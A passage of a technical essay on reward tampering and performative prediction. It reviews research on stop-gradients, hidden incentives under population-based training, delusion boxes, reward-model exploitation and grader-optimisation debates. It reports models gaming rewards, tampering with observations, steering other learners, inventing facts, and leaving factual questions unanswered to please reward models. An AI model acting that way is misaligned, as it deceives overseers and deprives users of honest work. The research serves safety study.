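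Kehrenberg and colleagues also split the slope of the expected loss into the same two terms. In simplified notation, for an outcome z with probability p(z; a),

slope = average of [∂ℓ/∂a] + average of [ℓ · ∂ log p(z; a)/∂a]

Repeated gradient descent uses only the first average. It takes one step on the data that the current model has produced, then collects new data. The second average is the effect of the model on the data. It multiplies the loss by the slope of a log-probability and contains no derivative of the outcome, so someone who knows how the probabilities depend on a can estimate this average from samples, even if no differentiable path runs through the world.

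The safety literature reached this topic through *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions or make forecasts. A scoring rule rewards an oracle for its forecast once the outcome is known. Under a *proper* rule, the oracle gets its highest expected score by reporting its true beliefs, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasts that do affect the outcome. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after it is published. Under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never a fixed point, and errors above 5 to 10% were common in their simulations. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as they like, provided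 the forecast's influence is bounded. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, so changing the scoring rule is not a general remedy.

Changing how the oracle optimises the score does remove the incentive. Let f(p) be the true probability after the oracle announces p, and S the expected score. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson (2023) compare S(p, f(p)) with S(p, sg(f(p))), where the stop-gradient sg treats f(p) as given. They show that the solutions of the stop-gradient version are exactly the fixed points, where f(p) = p.

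Some fixed points are much worse than others. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose forecast of a bank run affects how many readers withdraw their money:

f(p) = p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the oracle forecasts a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run, the forecast makes itself accurate. If training repeatedly moves the forecast to the probability that the last one produced, any start below 60% leads to 10% and any start above it leads to 90%. The block gives the oracle no credit for choosing between these outcomes, so the arbitrary starting forecast determines whether the bank will probably survive. Without the block, an oracle with a standard quadratic score does best by forecasting a 100% chance of a run. The true probability is then 94.6%, and the expected score is 0.892, compared with 0.82 for an accurate forecast of either 10% or 90%.

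Treutlein and Hudson acknowledge that searching for fixed points could itself have bad consequences. They think the safest oracles predict only things they cannot influence.

Ordinary training often contains this block even when nobody added it. After a forecast, the software receives the outcome as a plain number and holds it constant when differentiating the score. Averaging the resulting slopes gives only the direct term. Policy-gradient methods estimate the full derivative, which is the slope of the average score and includes the change in how often each outcome occurs.

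### What trial and error picks up

REINFORCE and other policy-gradient methods learn from the returns alone, so if an action raises θ and the higher θ raises the return, the action gets credit for the whole increase.

Suppose the assistant in the example writes 1.33 pages, the length at which the blocked gradient is zero, and sometimes tries a report a tenth of a page longer or shorter.

| Length tried | Score with θ held at 1.33 | Score after θ has responded |
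|---|---|---|
| 1.23 | 0.884 | 0.853 |
| 1.33 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| 1.43 | 0.884 | 0.920 |

With θ held fixed, both changes in length score slightly worse, so the assistant keeps its current length. If readers have adjusted before the score arrives, the longer report scores higher and the policy moves towards 2 pages. The slope between the outer two scores in the last column is 0.33, equal to the deleted term a/4 at this length. A stop-gradient on θ would not change any of these scores.

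The effect appears only if θ changes within the period whose rewards count towards the action. If readers adjust over a month and each training episode lasts a day, their response falls in later episodes and the action that caused it gets no credit. Lengthening the episodes can bring the effect back without changing the reward function or the gradient code.

The closest mathematical treatment comes from research on agents that influence how other agents learn. Early methods differentiated through the other agent's learning rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) show that an ordinary policy gradient works without those derivatives. They treat the other agent's parameters as a hidden part of the environment and its learning rule as part of how the environment changes. One long episode contains many games, with the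 other agent updating its parameters between them, so influencing that agent becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The same argument could apply if the other agent were replaced by a reward function that learns from feedback between episodes.

Their theorem also explains why a careless implementation can miss the effect. The other agent usually learns from a batch of B games played in parallel, so one action in one game shifts its update by only about 1/B. But the shift then affects all B games in the next round. The correct gradient credits each action with

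(1/B) · (remaining reward in the same game and episode) + (1/B) · (reward in all later episodes, summed over all B games)

and adds up these contributions over the batch instead of averaging them. Meulemans and colleagues found that a simpler policy gradient, which ignores the parallel games, gives too much weight to the current episode and loses the signal for influencing the other agent. A reward model that learns from a thousand rated conversations at a time would pose the same difficulty. Each conversation moves it very little, and an algorithm that follows conversations separately could easily miss the gain.

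Language models can learn this kind of influence. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small language models on repeated two-player games. One model updated its parameters after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, called the shaper, updated only after five episodes, so its return included the effects of its moves on its opponent's learning. The shaper influenced its opponent only through play, and it saw the latest moves and a running count of past outcomes but not the opponent's parameters. When both models learned in the ordinary way, they ended up betraying each other in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper steered its opponent towards outcomes it could exploit in three competitive games, and towards better joint results in two cooperative ones. The models were small, though, and players chose between only two moves.

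Developers already train language models over periods longer than one attempt. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), an agent makes several attempts at the same task and keeps their transcripts. The reward function stays the same, so the agent can earn more reward only by getting better at the task. If the reward function were learning between attempts, the same training could also reinforce actions that influence it.

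Shortening the horizon has the opposite effect. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent on each step's immediate reward plus an approval score for that step. Its theorem uses the kind of causal influence diagram described earlier to show that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The diagram includes the agent's training objective but omits anything else that selects among trained agents.

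### Why learning often ignores the gain

Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* (2019) tries to explain why so much training stops short of full optimisation if full optimisation earns a higher score. Demski uses "partial agency" to mean optimising a quantity through some channels of influence while ignoring others. In the standard example, a good predictor whose belief doesn't match the world changes the belief and leaves the world alone, even though changing either could reduce the error.

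Demski's argument is about how training assigns credit. Suppose a network could answer one question slightly worse in a way that made the next question much easier. Training on the first question weakens the parts of the network that made the answer worse. Training on the second strengthens the parts that answered it well, which need not be the parts that made it easy. Other parts can therefore be strengthened on the second question without having been weakened on the first, and Demski compares them to parasites. The manipulating part is weakened a little each time it acts and gets no special credit for the result, so it tends to disappear.

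The manipulation can survive if its drawbacks and benefits both fall on the same part of the network, but Demski considers this arrangement fragile. Reinforcement learning is different because, by design, it credits earlier actions with later rewards.

One reader suggested that the argument rests on the usual assumption that training examples are independent. Demski replied that the same thing happens in an idealised predictor that doesn't make this assumption. It ranks hypotheses by how well they predict, regardless of which of them influenced the data, so a hypothesis that benefits from another's manipulation overtakes the one that loses accuracy by manipulating. Treutlein and Hudson find a similar effect in a model of a prediction market. If each trader has little weight, a trader's score depends mostly on accuracy, and the market settles close to a fixed point.

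Demski had long expected attempts to build partial agents to fail under the pressure towards full agency. In the essay, Demski asks whether someone could always do better by using every channel, and tentatively answers that learning produces partial agency by default, since it means doing similar things repeatedly and getting feedback on each attempt. Demski doesn't extend this to every algorithm, and in the discussion limits the claim to cases where "the rules of the game remain intact". A sufficiently intelligent system might change those rules, and a trained network might develop goals of its own, which a later section discusses.

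The argument also depends on who benefits. In the same discussion, a reader proposed that evolutionary algorithms would favour manipulation, but later withdrew that claim. If all members of a population share one environment, those that don't manipulate it benefit as much as those that do. But if each member has its own copy of the environment, a manipulator keeps its gains, and selection can favour it.

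### An outer loop that brings the incentive back

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran the founding experiments on this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. It can be desirable, as when a collision warning leads drivers to avoid the predicted crash. Krueger and colleagues focused on cases where a learner could raise its score by causing such a shift, but its designers would rather it didn't. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there. They list tampering with reward signals that come from people among the dangers.

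They suspected that meta-learning, in which an outer loop improves the learners themselves, would reveal hidden incentives. Their main outer loop was *population-based training*. Many learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, the method replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. It then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The copies include the learned parameters, so the outer loop can directly select behaviour that no gradient step would have produced.

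They built two small tests, each of which lets a learner improve its future performance by performing worse now. In the supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected squared error at that step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, and therefore perfectly predictable. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number, so doing this repeatedly lowers the total error in the long run if the first number's variance is greater than 0.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts more error now to reduce error later.

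In the reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Each time the agent cooperates, it lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, so the previous move works much like a weight tile that the agent set one step earlier. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The designers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should count only the present reward and defect. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

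Without an outer loop, the standard algorithms almost always passed both tests. With population-based training, large populations often failed, although the loss, the rewards and the short-sighted inner learners were unchanged. The outer loop scored each learner only on its performance in the last step of the interval, but this was enough to favour cooperators. On that step, a steady cooperator earns 0 because it cooperated the step before, while a steady defector earns −0.5. The inner algorithm pushes every learner towards defection, but the outer loop keeps replacing defectors with cooperators.

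Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and with shorter intervals, which let the outer loop intervene more often.

Some populations failed even with an interval of one step, when the outer loop's horizon is no longer than the inner one's. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between cooperating and being in a situation with higher rewards, which arises because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago too. To separate this effect from that of a longer horizon, they tested two other algorithms.

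One of them used REINFORCE as the outer loop to maximize total reward over the whole interval. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. This is the simplest form of the policy-gradient effect, since the total over several steps includes the benefits of earlier cooperation.

The other was Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop, so that only the correlation could mislead it. The agent took a random action 10% of the time. In 3 of 5 runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would look better, averaging 0 compared with −0.5 for cooperating. But when an agent usually cooperates, its first defection earns 0.5, which makes defecting look attractive. Further defections then earn −0.5 each, until the average for defecting falls back to that of cooperating. In the runs that failed, the estimated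 values of the two actions stayed close together.

This last result is fragile. In a larger set of 30 runs, which included the first five, 10 failed. All 30 runs used a special start, in which the agent was given one artificial memory of a bad defection and began as though it had just cooperated. Without this start, the agent always learned to defect. When the agent did learn to cooperate, it kept cooperating in runs of 50,000 steps, so cooperation wasn't just a brief phase of early learning.

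### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The next learner in a copy then gets any benefit from what the previous one did there, which in effect creates the parasites of Demski's argument. In a population of defectors, a lone cooperator earns −1 at every step while the learner that follows it earns 0.5, so the outer loop removes the cooperator.

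Rotating learners through copies of the environment reduced the unwanted behaviour to almost the level seen without an outer loop in both tests, and prevented the Q-learning agent from ever settling into cooperation. The main exception was a small population with a short interval between rotations. With 10 learners rotated at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence each other, and that each learner leaves a copy before the outer loop can reward it for what it did there. Engineers can arrange this in a simulator, but a household robot with one owner has no other copies of its environment to rotate through.

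A third experiment tested the idea in a simulated news service with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A small neural network predicted what each user would click on and put an article in the top position. Showing a type of article always increased that user type's interest in it. Users also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much they liked the top article. The network could therefore become more accurate by learning to predict clicks better, by changing what users liked, or by losing the users who were hard to predict.

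Krueger and colleagues compared 20 recommenders with and without population-based training in 20 matched trials. This outer loop copied the more accurate recommenders every 10 steps. It raised accuracy faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

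Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same accuracy, because faster drift might just be a side effect of better predictions. Population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive that the outer loop reveals. A test on a weak system could therefore give false reassurance about a stronger one trained the same way.

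Context swapping had no significant effect here on the speed or extent of the drift when combined with population-based training, and it mainly made learning harder without it. The copies of the news service started with the same users but became different over time, so a recommender that suited one copy no longer suited the next. The two small tests don't have this problem, because the best honest behaviour is the same in every copy.

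The simulation always produces some drift by design, so the experiment cannot show how much would occur on real services. The results also held only when the initial mix of users was roughly even and the audience changed faster than individual interests. The experiment does show that an outer loop can increase the drift while the inner learner and its loss stay the same. Treutlein and Hudson point out that a hyperparameter search could have the same effect if it compares training methods by their total loss over an episode. An engineer who compares several runs and keeps the one with the highest total reward could also have this effect.

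No direct replication of these tests seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent extension is Garcia Segura and colleagues' work on language models, but they deliberately trained the shaper to influence another learner. Krueger and colleagues, by contrast, designed their learner to ignore the future, but the outer loop still rewarded it for future outcomes.

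## What if the planner deceives a reward function it cannot change?

A planner can raise its reward by giving a frozen reward function misleading input. It can act in the world to corrupt the observations that reach the reward function. It can also mislead the reward function before acting, when its search through imagined futures finds a state that the world model predicts wrongly or the reward network scores too highly. Blocking the gradient into θ doesn't prevent either problem. Under some conditions, designers can remove the incentive to corrupt observations by basing the agent's reward on its beliefs instead of its observations. Errors in the learned models are harder to deal with, because a longer search tends to find more of them.

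### Corrupting real observations

In 2011 Ring and Orseau described the *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent control its own observations. They showed that reinforcement learning agents will choose to use the box. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls it a precise analogy to the rat experiment behind the word "wireheading", because the box raises the reward the agent observes.

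Everitt and colleagues built a small version of the problem into their gridworld. The agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, like pictures taped to a camera lens, and trying to add a fifth clears them all. The agent gets the most reward by visiting the diamond tile until fakes fill its view and then walking to the goal area, leaving the real diamond where it was.

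The reward weights are correct throughout, and nothing changes them. Current-reward optimisation doesn't help either, because the present weights give a fake diamond as much credit as a real one. If V₂ stands for the relation between the state and what the camera shows, and O₂ for the resulting observation, the path in the causal influence diagram is

A₁ → V₂ → O₂ → R₂

This path is the basis for Claim 6, that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward inputs. The incentive is weaker when the agent and the reward function share a camera, because an agent that covers the lens can't see where it is going. Giving the reward function its own camera removes that drawback, which strengthens the incentive.

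### Rewarding histories or beliefs

A *history-based* reward function scores everything the agent has seen and done so far, not just the latest observation. Claim 7 states that some history-based reward function avoids input tampering whenever a deterministic policy reliably does the task. The proof is that the full history shows which policy the agent has followed, so the reward function can reward the agent only while it follows the right one. In the gridworld, it would reward an agent that takes one step up, walks right and then stops.

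Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward function is useless in practice, because anyone who could write it could more easily program the policy directly. Designers want a reward function that detects when a task is finished and leaves the agent to find an efficient way to do it. History also can't protect the reward function from replacement, because the original function can't penalise the agent once a new function is running.

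A *belief-based* reward function scores the agent's estimate of the state. Many planning agents already compute such an estimate, called a belief state, which summarises past observations and actions to predict future ones. It might be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. Suppose the agent has taped a picture of a diamond over its lens, and its world model gives a 2% chance that a real diamond is in the goal area. The agent would get a reward of 1 if the function counted visible diamonds, but only 0.02 if it counted the expected number of real diamonds in the goal area. Taping up more pictures doesn't raise that estimate, so to get more reward the agent has to move the real diamond there.

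This works only if the world model tracks real diamonds rather than just pictures of them. Training the model to predict observations encourages such tracking in the gridworld, because the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it later, when the real diamonds will affect what it sees.

Hibbard proposed this solution in the 2012 journal version of the paper on model-based utility functions, and compared it to his own reasons for avoiding methamphetamine. His model predicts that addiction would stop him from valuing his health and his relations with his wife. He values these now, so he doesn't take the drug. He concedes that the method needs an accurate model, but points out that an agent with an inaccurate one will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For instance, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. That reply deals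 with models that are wrong about ordinary things, but a model can also be right almost everywhere and wrong in a few states that only a determined search would find.

### Why the world model then needs protection

When the reward depends on beliefs, changing how the world model encodes them can alter the reward as much as changing θ. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One world model might encode this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward equals the first number, switching models cuts it from 0.9 to 0.1, although neither the world nor the agent's confidence has changed. Either tampering or further training of the world model could cause such a switch.

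The agent can handle such changes in the same two ways as changes to θ. According to Claim 8, a TI-considering agent, which foresees how its later self will act, may have an instrumental goal to preserve the model. It could also let the model change and adjust the reward function to match, so that its later self keeps the same goal. According to Claim 9, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence future models. Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the world model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Claim 9 also requires the agent to assume that its later selves won't treat the new model as evidence about the state.

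Removing the incentive to change the world model doesn't guarantee that the reward function will interpret the model's contents correctly. If the reward function scores some belief states as a finished task when the task isn't finished, the agent can collect reward by getting into one of them. Protecting the model at least keeps its encoding stable, so someone could in principle learn to decode it.

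The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. If no observation ever reveals whether the diamond has reached the goal area, training a model to predict observations does not encourage it to represent that fact, and no reward function can recover it. If such observations are possible, the reward function can withhold reward until the beliefs clearly show that the task is finished, which gives the agent an incentive to check.

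### Tomato watering with language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small test environments from 2017, into text and ran four language models on them without further training. Each environment computes the observed reward that the agent earns and a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted. In Tomato Watering, an input-tampering task, the agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but it can use a bucket that makes every plant appear watered.

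| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The best possible scores are roughly 55 for the observed reward and 15 for the hidden one, so no model did well by either measure. Çağatan and Zhao say the large gaps for the two GPT models are consistent with exploiting the observation channel.

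However, the prompts gave the models the grid, their identity in it and the available actions, but didn't describe the goal or the reward. Çağatan and Zhao left these out so that the models wouldn't recognise a published test and imitate the safe answer. As a result, a model that hadn't been asked to water tomatoes could have used the bucket out of curiosity or confusion. Confusion did explain a result in another environment, where Qwen3-235B-Thinking seemed to accept being shut down. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect.

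The effect of stating the goal was tested only in Boat Race, where an agent can earn reward by stepping back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without being told, so missing instructions accounted for a large part of the problem there, but not all of it. Nobody knows how much of the gap in Tomato Watering would remain with clear instructions. The experiment also can't show whether training would teach a model to use the bucket, because the reinforcement learning runs did not include Tomato Watering.

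### Searching imagined states for errors

The planner can also find false inputs without touching a camera. It picks the plan with the highest score, which may be high because the plan is good or because the learned models overrate it. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is to find one that the models badly overrate.

Suppose the reward network scores an ordinary plan at its true value, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. One plan in 1,000 has a true value of 0 but receives a score of 5. The planner draws plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score.

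| Plans compared | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 3.53 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

Comparing more plans helps up to about 30. After that, the score keeps rising while the true value falls, so the score alone doesn't reveal the decline.

Not every error in a reward model makes more search harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds the same constant to every score still ranks all outputs correctly, so choosing the best of more samples does no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the kind of output the search looks for.

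A planner that learns by backpropagation can find overrated plans by following the reward's gradient. The stop-gradient on θ preserves, by design, ∂R/∂ŝ, the reward's response to a change in the predicted state. Researchers use the same kind of derivative, with the network's weights fixed, to make adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a trained network give the wrong answer. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how this happens in planning. Nothing keeps the optimised actions close to the behaviour in the training data, so they drive the world model into states that were rare or absent in training. Its errors there are large, and even small errors accumulate over the predicted steps.

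While θ is frozen, the reward network can't learn from its mistakes. If it wrongly gives a state a score of 5, it will do so again after the plan has failed, and further training will lead the planner back to that state. If the network learned from human judgements, correcting the score requires a person to notice the failure and label it, and then someone to unfreeze the network.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that such errors are almost unavoidable in principle. It calls a world model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that is actually better. If the agent can adjust its action probabilities by small amounts in any direction, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. This holds even among nearly optimal policies. The same theorem covers reward functions. If the agent has only a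 finite list of policies, there is always an imperfect but useful reward function that never reverses a pair, apart from degenerate cases, but there is no such guarantee for world models. The proof doesn't establish how large the reversals are or whether a planner will find them, so those questions need experiments.

### How often planners and policies exploit learned models

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured what happens to a plan as the search continues. They used published world models that predict the future as a list of image features, with a fixed rule that scores a plan by how close its predicted end is to a picture of the goal. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 best, samples new ones around them and repeats this 30 times. Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator after every round, which planners normally don't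 do.

In a task called Wall, where the agent must get through a door between two rooms, success over 148 problems peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the world model predicted that the plans were getting ever closer to the goal. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. With another common planner, this failure rate was 68%. Across thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, it was between 14% and 68% in seven and 8% or less in the other six.

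Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to an error in the training data. The agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions. The model learned both, so it underestimated how far an action would change the position, and the planner exploited this with actions that were too large. The usual test of prediction accuracy did not detect the error. The model's predicted distance to the goal distinguished plans that failed from plans that worked only about as well as guessing.

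Search against a frozen reward model shows the same rise and fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. On school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The language model did not change, so having more answers to choose from was enough to cause the decline.

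Training a policy against a reward model is a slower form of search. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama policies against reward models from both families. They treated the average score from two larger reward models as the measure of true quality. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward was not matched by a gain in that measure. True quality levelled off but did not collapse, which they attribute to a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

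The policies learned the behaviours that their reward models overrated. The Qwen reward model favoured confident detail, and policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent laws, novels and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, compared with 83% and 95% before training. The Llama reward model favoured answers that appeared diligent. One policy trained on it left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10%, and the other left 98% unanswered, up from 21%, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. The standard used to judge answers in this experiment is also learned, but separate language models that compared pairs of answers agreed with it about 85% of the time.

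In other experiments the true score did fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with rewards based on written lists of criteria (rubrics). On a different set of medical questions, the trusted score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the imperfect score rose to 72%. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy for a robot assembly task on rewards from a model that judges images. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

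### What the remedies cost

Several remedies are comparable because Tian and colleagues tried them with the same planner on Wall.

| Remedy | Final plans that succeed | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| None, 30 rounds of search | 39% | |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% | lowers success on both other tasks where they tried it |
| Stop the search early | 56% | needs test problems to find the stopping point |
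| Penalise disagreement within an ensemble | 61% | needs four more world models |
| Round-trip check | 76% | can hurt planners that didn't need it |
| Correct the data and retrain | 82–85% | someone has to find the error |

The round-trip check uses a small extra network to estimate the total action that would lead from one predicted state to the next. If the estimate differs from the planned action, the plan gets a penalty. This added at most 3.1% to planning time in tests. But where the planner had rarely gone wrong, the check brought no significant gain, and on one such task success fell from 67% to 52%. The check requires a prediction that can be compared with the actions that supposedly caused it, and a single number from a reward network doesn't allow a similar comparison.

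Replanning can also repair much of the damage. When the agent could act, look at the result and plan again, with each search limited to 10 rounds, the ordinary planner solved 88% of the Wall problems with its first two plans. This works only if the agent can recover from its first mistake and its observations are accurate.

Limiting how far ahead the agent plans reduces the damage from a bad world model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formula for a safe horizon:

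H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here δ is the model's largest error in the probabilities of the next state, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than H, no policy can be more than ε better than another in the model but more than ε worse in reality. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Planning 101 steps ahead with the same guarantee requires reducing δ to 0.0001, a hundredfold reduction in error for roughly nine times the horizon. With a short horizon, the agent misses plans whose benefits come later. The guarantee also depends on the reward function being right.

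An *ensemble* scores each plan with several models and can lower a plan's score when the models disagree. Training and running an ensemble takes several times as much compute as using one model, and it can't detect errors that all its models share. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles of separately pretrained reward models work better than ensembles of reward models fine-tuned from the same network. Even separately pretrained models share some errors, so ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

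*Pessimism* subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. Yu and colleagues measure uncertainty by reversing the curiosity bonus of Burda and colleagues. They train a predictor to reproduce a hidden layer of the frozen reward model on typical answers, and treat a large prediction error as a sign that an answer is unusual. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 answers rose from 71.5% to 81.1% on school maths and from 1.7% to 11.0% on the hard reasoning tasks. The penalty takes about as much computation as the reward.

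On the hard tasks, though, ignoring the reward model and choosing by the penalty alone, which favors the most typical answer, gave 22.1%, twice as much as combining the two. The reward model was doing more harm than good there. But an agent that always does the typical thing can't find an unusual plan that is better. Yu and colleagues make this criticism of a stricter method, which keeps the whole range of chosen answers close to typical ones. Caution can also backfire later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that conservative training on fixed data amplified reward hacking once the model began learning from new experience.

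Other methods check the learned models more directly. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains robot policies in imagination and adds a model that scores how reliable each imagined trajectory is, but this model is also learned, so the designers have to trust it too. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* retrains the world model on the trajectories the planner produces, which requires finding out what those actions would really lead to. Wang and colleagues replaced the reward with the trusted one for a random share of answers and penalized large discrepancies between the two. Raising that share from 2% to 20%, with the expected penalty unchanged, improved the policy's win rate by about 4 points. It also requires ten times as many trusted judgements, which are expensive if people have to make them.

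### Should an agent search for highly graded plans at all?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that designers should avoid this kind of agent instead of patching it. He objects to any design in which an actor looks for plans that a grader will score highly. Suppose the designers want diamonds and the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. An actor that optimizes only for the grade will choose the plan that scores highest, even if that plan fools the grader instead of producing diamonds. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so a wide enough search will include some that fool the grader. The grader would have to be right about every plan the actor could come up with, and Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence.

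Turner objects to agents that treat a high grade as the purpose of planning. This argument doesn't involve reward tampering. It applies even if the grader is a mathematical function that no action can reach, so freezing θ doesn't answer it. The argument doesn't rule out using grades during training, or comparing a few plans and taking the best.

His alternative is an agent that values something directly, rather than valuing an evaluator's judgement of it. He imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard. One child cares only about what she would judge to be hard work. As he becomes cleverer, he finds flaws in her judgement, and eventually finds plans that she would rate far too highly. Another child cares about working hard. He can also make mistakes when he evaluates his plans, but he has no motive to seek out plans that exploit those mistakes.

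Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that developers may be unable to build powerful AI without planning. No known method safely replaces it, and refusing to build planners helps only if planning proves ineffective or everyone can be persuaded to avoid it. Even then, agents might learn to plan internally. Christiano thought the closest thing to a solution was to plan with a goal that doesn't reward taking power from people. Christiano also distinguished a grader in the outside world, which an agent might manipulate through dangerous actions, from one that scores plans inside the agent. The planner can still fool the internal grader, but Christiano saw no link between that and dangerous actions or the range of things the agent can do. Turner answered that open-ended tasks do make the problem worse, because it is probably much harder to find a video game position that manipulates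 the person grading it than a real situation that does.

Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, accepted that planners will exploit errors in a grader but thought the alternative had a similar problem, because training might instill the wrong values. A child might come to value challenging work instead of hard work, and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. If the designers once mistakenly reward an agent for a picture of a diamond, it may come to value pictures of diamonds and pursue them with all its ability. Shah also argued that a grader only needs to be good enough that the particular agent can't exploit its errors. Considering only two or three plans is not automatically safe, because something has to generate those plans.

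Turner replied that imperfect values are much less dangerous than an imperfect grader, since the agent uses its values to guide the search and does not search for flaws in them. Shah was not convinced that the two designs differ, and they did not settle the question. In Turner's own sketch, a value-driven agent repeatedly modifies a plan to improve its internal estimate of how many diamonds the plan will produce, which looked to Shah like searching for a high grade. Turner said the difference comes from how the agent was trained. An agent trained to produce diamonds will think of plans about diamonds, while one trained to get high grades will also think of plans about the grader.

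A planner trained only to raise the output of a frozen reward network is the kind of agent Turner warns about. The Wall results support his claim that hard search finds plans the models overrate. They also give some support to Shah's view that partial robustness can be enough. With the round-trip check, the planner went on to lose 10% of solved problems, down from 52% without it. But that planner compared only 9,000 short action sequences per problem, and none could involve studying the check and working out how to get past it.

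## How can the reward be corrected without letting the agent steer the correction?

A permanently frozen reward function keeps its errors, and a planner will keep exploiting them. Correcting them takes new data, but if the data come from the agent's own activity, the agent can influence what the reward function learns. Several methods let people keep correcting the reward while giving the agent little or no incentive to bias the correction in its favour. All need strong assumptions, and they become harder to apply when the agent can change what people want.

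### Freezing the reward or training it further

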